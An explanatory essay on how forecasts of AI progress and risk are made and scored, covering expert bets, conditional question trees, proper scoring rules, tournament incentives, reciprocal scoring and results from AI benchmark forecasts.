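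The sceptics were also less willing to trust long theoretical arguments. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. One suggested that worried people have to rely on such arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that needing the arguments doesn't make them any better, and that their failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the arguments are weak. But those records don't cover anything like AI in 2100, since most research on forecasting concerns events within two years, and this makes the reply less convincing.

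A version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), has since passed peer review. Its 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond to the same questions. The lack of agreement isn't unusual, though. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

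### Finding more informative questions

FRI also tested whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting websites do. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before that date that would change the estimate a lot and said how much each would change it. A diagram of these events branches like a tree.

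The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. One is about AI systems taking over administrative power from people. It resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions that they had selected from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones, and among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The most informative question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response, would remove 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with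 0.3% for the most informative popular question.

A ninefold difference is impressive, but eight people's forecasts are little evidence for the exact figure, and some of those forecasts took under a minute. The comparison questions were also rather easy to beat, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them rather than ones that would change their minds about extinction. 6.3% is still a small share, so neither study found a question that would come close to settling the argument.

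### Two bets

People who disagree about AI can also bet on it, so that they lose money if they are wrong. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI image generators would be able to combine objects as instructed within three years. The best systems then could draw a raven and a key but struggled to put the key in the raven's beak. The bet listed five prompts of this kind, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. To win, Alexander needed an AI to get three of the five right, with ten attempts at each.

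Three months later Alexander announced that he had won the bet, based on images from Google's Imagen. Imagen didn't generate people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected that the pictures weren't quite right. Workers at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, also judged the images and decided against him, so he agreed to wait. In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn the scenes correctly, the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

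A rule about substitutions and an agreement that only the judge could declare a winner would have prevented the early quarrel. The bet also did not specify what a win would mean. Alexander correctly predicted that image generators would overcome such mistakes, but he had argued that they would do so mainly by getting bigger. GPT-4o makes images in a different way from the systems of 2022, so his reason may have been wrong.

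At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

Seven of the tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film
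- doing the same for a new novel
- writing short biographies without inventing anything
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without made-up cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs eight of the ten to win, so the judges would have to accept at least one of these three, and they have a lot of discretion in deciding what is "worthy of" a prize.

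The bet is open until the end of 2027. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. This differs from the bet, which allows several systems to share the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games and the operating system that Google's agents wrote are relevant to two of the tasks, but they don't show that AI can do either. The puzzle games are much simpler than most video games, and Google has not released the operating system's code, so outsiders can't check it for bugs.

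### What odds and stakes add

The odds show how confident at least one of the two men should be. If money were the only consideration, Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least

20,000 ÷ 22,000 = 91%

If the ten tasks were independent and equally difficult, Brundage would need to give each one about an 89% chance. By the same calculation, Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is below 91%. We can therefore infer a lot about Brundage's view from the bet, but almost nothing about Marcus's. They later added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any doubt of Marcus's.

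Stakes discourage people from claiming more confidence than they have, but they also discourage people who can't afford to lose from betting, even if they are right. In this bet the winnings go to charity rather than to either man, but both get publicity, which may be worth more to them than $2,000. A bet with one threshold also wastes information, because Brundage loses the same amount whether AI completes seven of the ten tasks or none. Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by giving probabilities and having somebody score them.

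### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

AI developers have an advantage over other forecasters because they can train small models first and see how performance improves with size. OpenAI recorded a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before it finished training the model. It published the forecast and the results in March 2023 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

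OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted this curve, where C is the amount of computation and α and k are constants:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

The left side is the average surprisal of a correct solution, which falls towards zero as a model gets better. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reported that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

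This is good evidence that some scores are predictable. It would be stronger if OpenAI had published the forecast before the results, because outsiders have to take the company's word that the forecast came first. OpenAI also chose problems that small models could sometimes solve. Forecasters can't extrapolate a pass rate for problems that small models never solve, and success on those problems may be what would surprise people most.

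The same report describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which a trend would have misled forecasters. A model reads about a gamble, its odds and its outcome, and has to say whether taking the gamble was a good decision. A gamble with good odds is a good decision even if it loses. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, apparently because they judged more by the outcome. GPT-4 got nearly everything right, although anyone who extended the trend would have expected it to do very badly. Forecasters who rely on a trend should therefore assign some probability to a reversal, even if the trend has been smooth.

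### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good at forecasting. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

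In July FRI had reported that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of forecasting questions, meaning that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither result shows that AI is better than the best people. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts of events years away.

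AI forecasters could make detailed registrations much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An enthusiast and a sceptic could ask the same AI how likely a benchmark score is if progress is fast and how likely it is if progress is slow. Dividing one answer by the other would give them a likelihood ratio that neither had chosen.

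That use depends on conditional forecasts, where there is less reason to trust AI. In about 2025, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the task. They have improved since then, but the results from ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup don't show by how much.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the condition never comes true, the forecast can't be tested, and if it does, there is only one outcome to compare it with. FRI's researchers are trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, then compare an AI's conditional forecasts with how often each outcome followed.

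## How scoring rules work and what they can settle

Nobody can replay the real world as FRI's researchers replay Freeciv, so a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance sees only one outcome, and that outcome can't prove the forecast right or wrong. A scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a numerical score. A single score means little by itself, but people can average scores over many forecasts or compare the scores of two forecasters who answered the same question.

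### Two scores for the olympiad medal

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

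The logarithmic score is surprisal under another name. Statisticians usually calculate it with natural logarithms, which give an answer in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Published scores use different scales. Higher is better on some and worse on others, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. In March 2026 FRI began to report ForecastBench results on a scale where that forecaster gets 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. For all the scores below, lower is better, and the Brier scores run from 0 to 1.

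In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%.

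| Group | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty | Brier score if there had been no medal | Logarithmic penalty if there had been no medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.955 | 3.77 nats | 0.001 | 0.02 nats |
| Experts | 0.835 | 2.45 nats | 0.007 | 0.09 nats |

Both groups scored badly, and the superforecasters scored worse. Without a medal, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only by a tiny amount.

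### Why forecasters should report what they believe

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report gives them a worse expected score.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes three lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

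q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which happens only when p equals q.

The plain distance between forecast and outcome looks like a simpler and gentler penalty, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). If q is below 50%, this gets smaller all the way down to p = 0. A forecaster who believes 30% would expect these penalties:

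| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening does best on average by saying 30% under the Brier score, but by saying 0% under the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Scoring AI forecasts by plain distance would therefore reward people for claiming to be certain when they aren't.

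Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how badly an improper score can mislead. They used 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the five runs. The real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread suggested, so a sensible score should improve when the spread is widened. Under four proper scores, the forecasts scored best when the spread was widened by factors between 1.6 and 2.4. Under a linear score, which is related to the plain distance, they scored best when the spread was shrunk to a twentieth of its size.

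Another common method counts a forecast as right if the outcome given the higher probability happened. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit. It would count the superforecasters and the experts as equally wrong about the medal.

### Where the two scores disagree

A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives the largest possible Brier penalty, which is 1, and good forecasts on later questions can offset it. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for the same mistake is infinite, so later forecasts cannot offset it.

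The two rules also treat small probabilities differently. Suppose one event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, while another has a 50% chance and the forecaster says 41%. Under the Brier score, the second error adds a hundred times as much to the expected penalty as the first (0.0081 against 0.000081). Under the logarithmic score, the two errors add about the same amount (0.016 nats against 0.014).

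For this reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for questions about human extinction, where one person may say 1% and another 0.1%. They also discuss a proposal to penalize forecasters more for underestimating such risks than for overestimating them, because an underestimate could lead to far more deaths. They reject the proposal because the scoring rule would no longer be proper and the forecasts would lose credibility. They think policy-makers should first get an honest probability and then decide how cautious to be.

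### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster discriminates well if they can tell events that will happen from events that won't. The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score combines the two:

average Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives formulas for calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty. The first two use groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often all the events did, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where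 b is the share of all the events that happened, so it depends only on the questions.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Ana gives every event a 30% chance. Ben gives 40 events a 60% chance, and 24 of them happen. He gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them happen. Cleo splits the events into the same two groups as Ben but gives them chances of 90% and 0%.

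| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 nats |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.46 nats |
| Cleo | 0.21 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.192 | Infinite |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Cleo is overconfident but still has a better Brier score than Ana. Cleo ranks last on the logarithmic score because six of the events she called impossible happened.

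A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Judging whether the superforecasters were poorly calibrated about AI would require comparing many of their AI forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring forecasts of numbers

Many forecasts about AI concern quantities, such as the next model's time horizon. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every possible threshold. For each length of time, it treats the forecast as an answer to the question "will the horizon be this long or shorter?" and adds up the results:

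CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

F(y) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of y or less, and x is the actual result. The term 1[y ≥ x] equals 1 when the threshold y is at or above x, and 0 when it is below.

Suppose a forecaster thinks horizons of 4, 8 and 12 hours are equally likely, and the result is 10 hours.

| Thresholds | Forecast chance that the horizon is shorter | Was it shorter? | Brier score | Range covered | Penalty |
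|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 hours | 1/3 | No | 0.11 | 4 hours | 0.44 hours |
| 8 to 10 hours | 2/3 | No | 0.44 | 2 hours | 0.89 hours |
| 10 to 12 hours | 2/3 | Yes | 0.11 | 2 hours | 0.22 hours |

The total is 1.56 hours. A forecaster who was certain of 4 hours would get a penalty of 6 hours, the size of the error. The CRPS is proper and, unlike the logarithmic score, gives credit for coming close. The logarithmic score would give the forecaster in the table an infinite penalty for assigning no probability to 10 hours. Time horizons grow by doubling, so it may be better to measure the error in doublings than in hours. Otherwise a few forecasts about the longest horizons could dominate the comparison.

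Forecasters often give only a range, and Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score for this too. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The forecaster in the earlier example was 90% sure of a horizon between two and four hours, and the result was seven, so the penalty is 2 + 20 × 3 = 62 hours. The penalty would have been only 6 hours for a range of two to eight hours, and 19 hours for a very cautious range of one to 20 hours.

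### From scores to beliefs

The two groups' logarithmic penalties for the medal differ by 3.77 − 2.45 = 1.32 nats. This difference is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

−ln(2.3%) − (−ln(8.6%)) = ln(8.6 ÷ 2.3) = ln(3.7)

The experts gave the medal a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The difference between the two groups' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, which is also the amount Bayes' rule adds to the log odds when updating between them. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out this connection in 1952 and called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence.

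Someone who had thought the experts and the superforecasters equally likely to have the right probability should have become 79% confident in the experts after the medal. Without a medal, the likelihood ratio would have been only 1.07 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, and confidence in the experts would have fallen from 50% to 48%.

The 0.12 difference between the Brier scores ranks the two groups in the same order, but it has no such interpretation, so it can't be used in Bayes' rule.

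The likelihood ratio only compares two sets of probabilities. It doesn't show that the experts' forecast was good, since a forecast of 50% would have beaten theirs by 5.8 to 1. It also doesn't show that the experts had the right reasons. An expert might have given a higher probability because they expected language models to learn to reason, or because they expected companies to build special systems for the contest.

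### Why four outcomes are not four independent tests

The same tournament included three AI benchmarks whose results far exceeded expectations: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
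| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. The logarithmic penalties would total 10.38 nats for the superforecasters and 6.21 for the experts, a difference of 4.17, which is the natural logarithm of 65. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups would become more than 98% confident in the experts.

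But the outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that helped on all four tests. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 that models would soon beat expectations on MATH would probably have raised their forecast for MMLU. The chance of both results is therefore higher than the product of the two separate forecasts.

How much this matters depends on how closely each group thought the outcomes were linked, which can't be worked out from their separate forecasts. The chance that all four happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If both groups thought the outcomes were as closely linked as their forecasts allow, the superforecasters in effect gave the whole set a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. The likelihood ratio is then 3.7, the same as for the medal alone.

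The evidence could even favour the superforecasters, by more than 11 to 1, if they thought the four outcomes were closely linked and the experts thought the outcomes were independent. The experts would then have given all four together only a 0.2% chance. It is hard to believe that the groups differed so much on this, but the eight percentages don't rule it out.

Gneiting and Raftery give the correct calculation for outcomes that arrive in order. It multiplies the probability of each outcome given all the earlier ones. Here are some made-up figures that are consistent with the real separate forecasts:

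| Outcome | Superforecasters, given the rows above | Experts, given the rows above | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| QuALITY | 75% | 85% | 1.1 |
| IMO gold | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |

The product is now about 7 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 87% instead of 98%. Most of the evidence comes from the first surprise and the medal, because both groups would have expected the middle two results after seeing the first surprise.

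Forecasters can provide such figures by recording conditional forecasts at the start or by forecasting the remaining questions again each time one resolves. Repeated forecasting is easier and rewards people who learn quickly from a surprise. A group that started out too pessimistic about AI progress but corrected itself after the MATH result would lose little on the later questions.

### How many questions it takes

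By mid-2025, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, too few to detect any but large differences in skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many yes-or-no questions it would take to show that a forecaster beats a prediction market. If the forecaster's true advantage is 0.02 in Brier score, a test needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. By the same arithmetic, a test with 38 questions would reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.06 or more, and with fewer independent questions the advantage would have to be even larger.

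*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed against one whose forecasts contained random errors. The worse forecaster won a 50-question tournament 24% of the time.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on the questions in Lu's study, which is better than the 0.149 that crowds of people scored in one earlier study but worse than the 0.121 they scored in another. The three studies used different questions, and Lu warns that such scores are not directly comparable. A person can get an excellent average just by answering easy questions. For example, someone who gives a 2% chance to each of a hundred events that nobody expects gets a Brier score of 0.0004 if none of them happens.

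Even if everyone answers the same questions, the selection can favour one side. In FRI's tournament, experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters did, which helped them on the AI questions but hurt them on climate technology. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. An enthusiast who cites only the four AI results and a sceptic who cites only the overall tie are both choosing the questions that suit them.

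### Comparing forecasters with a simple baseline

A Brier score of 0.15 may be impressive on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so researchers often compare it with the score of a simple rule. One such rule predicts no change, and another predicts that the current trend will continue.

Individual forecasters in FRI's tournament beat members of the public by a wide margin but did not beat either of these rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. According to FRI, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

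A baseline that does well on average can still fail badly on AI. No AI had won IMO gold by 2022, so a forecaster who strictly followed "no change" would have given the medal a probability of zero and received a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. The trend rule, which extends the existing trend, is a fairer baseline for AI forecasts. Forecasters who predict that progress will stall or accelerate should have to score better than this rule.

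Even a fair comparison with a baseline can tempt people to misreport. A skill score expresses the improvement as a percentage:

skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score

Suppose there is only one question, with a baseline forecast of 10%, and a forecaster believes the probability is 30%. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the baseline's, which is 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The same penalty therefore counts 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster gets the best expected skill score by saying about 0.5%, despite believing 30%.

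Gneiting and Raftery note that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible when there are many independent forecasts, but this helps little with a handful of linked questions about AI. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov avoid the problem by subtracting the forecaster's score from the baseline's instead of dividing one by the other. The forecaster can't affect the baseline's score, so the rule stays proper.

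### Prizes that reward the wrong forecasts

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Someone who wants to win a tournament may prefer a gamble. Suppose 100 people answer ten questions, each about an independent event with a 70% chance, and the best Brier score wins. If everyone honestly says 70%, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize. An entrant who instead says 100% every time will beat the other 99 if at least nine of the events happen, which has a 15% chance. This gamble improves the entrant's chance of winning even though it worsens their expected total from 2.1 to 3.0 (lower is better).

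Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that this incentive to exaggerate is common when only the top scorer wins. Paying everyone according to their score removes it. Witkowski and colleagues also designed two mechanisms that award a single prize and still make honest reporting each forecaster's best strategy. One of them almost always picks the best forecaster when there are enough events, but it works only if news about one event would not change anyone's forecast of another. Questions about AI progress often break that condition.

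Prizes can also make forecasts too cautious. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove that the best forecaster in a contest may improve their chance of winning by reporting more moderate probabilities than they believe. This can happen however many events the contest includes, contrary to a common assumption that long contests make people honest. They also find that two contestants will be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's ability and about the outcomes.

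Public rankings can have the same effect as money. In the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, participants received $150 regardless of accuracy, and a leaderboard displayed the 20 best Brier scores. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) warns that competing for rank in this way may remove the incentive to be honest. A pundit who wants to be famous for predicting the next AI breakthrough has a similar reason to exaggerate, because people remember one bold success better than a good average.

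### Scoring forecasts of events decades away

None of these rules can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 before that year, or at all if extinction happens. Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters a score within days. Organisers randomly divide people with good forecasting records into two separate teams, ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, and score each team on how close its prediction comes.

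The method relies on each team expecting the other to try to be accurate. If the teams also can't communicate, the most natural answer for both to choose is their best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares this to a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on questions that did resolve. People scored on how well they predicted other people's forecasts were as accurate about the outcomes as people scored on the outcomes with a proper rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that participants under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those scored on the outcomes.

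But these participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters, so the experiment didn't test whether two teams trying to predict each other's forecasts would settle on the truth. Accuracy on questions that resolve soon is also only indirect evidence of accuracy on questions that won't resolve for decades.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can't detect a mistake everyone shares. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster thought an AI had a 40% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025, but knew that other superforecasters would say about 2%. They would have earned the best score by reporting 2%. If they had reported 40%, they would have looked like a poor forecaster for three years, until an AI won gold and their forecast proved much closer than their colleagues'.

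Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions. They also warned that teams might collude, or save effort by giving an obvious answer they expect the other team to give too. Good rules can discourage collusion and laziness, but they can't correct a misconception that both teams hold.

FRI's tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

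A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict typical forecasts well without understanding anyone's arguments. Most participants thought extinction was unlikely, which would give people who agreed with them an advantage. Accuracy on real outcomes doesn't support the lower estimates either, since FRI found no significant link between participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their forecasts of long-term risks.

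Karger and colleagues recommend that every long-term question ask for a forecast of the event and a reciprocal forecast, which predicts the other team's answer. They also recommend asking for forecasts of early warning signs that will resolve within a few years. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly as the events get further away, but admit that nobody knows how quickly either kind loses accuracy. FRI's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them.

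## What scored forecasts of AI progress have shown

Several sets of AI forecasts have come due since 2022. Most of the scorers had run the contest or survey themselves, and a few were outsiders. Some forecasters graded their own forecasts, which let them decide how to score the unclear ones.

### A contest that turned on one day

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Superforecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. *Language models surprised us*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the first results for MATH and MMLU.

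| Benchmark | Best score at its launch | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. Steinhardt would have done worse, since he was surprised that they expected as much as 52% on MATH by 2025 and wrote that his own range might not have included 50%.

The MATH result came from a paper about a model called Minerva, which appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was still about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast of 13% would have been 6 points too high instead of 37 points too low. (The paper also mentions an unpublished score of about 20%. If the judge had accepted that, the forecast would have been 7 points too low.)

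Asking when a model would reach 50% on MATH would have made the result less sensitive to the exact publication date. The superforecasters in effect expected this in about 2025, and it happened three years earlier. A two-day delay would hardly have changed that gap. They did underestimate progress on MATH, but the size of their error for 2022 depended on a publication date that nobody could have forecast.

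### Forecasts made after the surprise

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. The best MMLU score, GPT-4's 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile. Both scores were near the middle of his forecasts, but two results are too few to show that he was well calibrated.

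Steinhardt graded himself, but he had published his numbers and his reasons beforehand, so readers can check both. He admits that the reasons were only partly right. For example, he had expected larger models to raise the scores but forgot that companies would also train them on more data. The paper behind the 69.6% describes another technique that added about 10 points, but the technique's training data broke the contest's rules. If the higher score had counted, his forecasts would probably have been too low on both benchmarks.

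Other forecasters adjusted less. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the olympiad forecasts, ran from June to October that year with 169 superforecasters and experts. In its first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva paper. They later raised their forecasts, but not enough. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the four AI outcomes known by mid-2025, including the 2.3% and 8.6% for the olympiad medal.

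Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 and the median expert 0.60. Across all 38 resolved questions, the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' errors about AI therefore don't show that they forecast badly in general or that they underestimate every technology.

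Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend, but that rule can fail too. When researchers introduced MATH in 2021, they found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, so extending that trend would have underestimated Minerva's score.

FRI found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so neither people who fear AI nor people who don't can yet say that the better forecasters agree with them. With 38 questions, though, FRI could easily have missed a weak link.

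Persuasion may have made one forecast less accurate. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's post checked the details and found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecast after discussion. The post itself predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. If spending turns out anywhere near that, the experts' initial forecast will have been better than their final one.

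### Two surveys of milestones

In 2016 and again in 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In 2023, Alexander graded the answers as an outsider in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestones reached sooner than the median forecast | Milestones later than the median forecast |
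|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 9 | 0 |

The 2016 forecasts split evenly overall but differed by field. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI advanced more slowly than the researchers expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it still hadn't by 2023.

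Forecasts in the 2022 survey were inaccurate. Researchers expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey. They also gave future dates for some milestones that had already been reached. The median respondent expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, though one had done so in 2019.

Still, the nine-to-nil score partly reflects when Alexander graded the forecasts. Every median forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024 or later, so in 2023 he could find milestones that had come early but none that were late.

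A better test uses the dates by which the researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance of being reached. Alexander reports that eight of the 32 milestones came before those dates, compared with the three or so expected if the researchers had been well calibrated. ChatGPT accounts for several of the eight, though, so they are not eight separate surprises.

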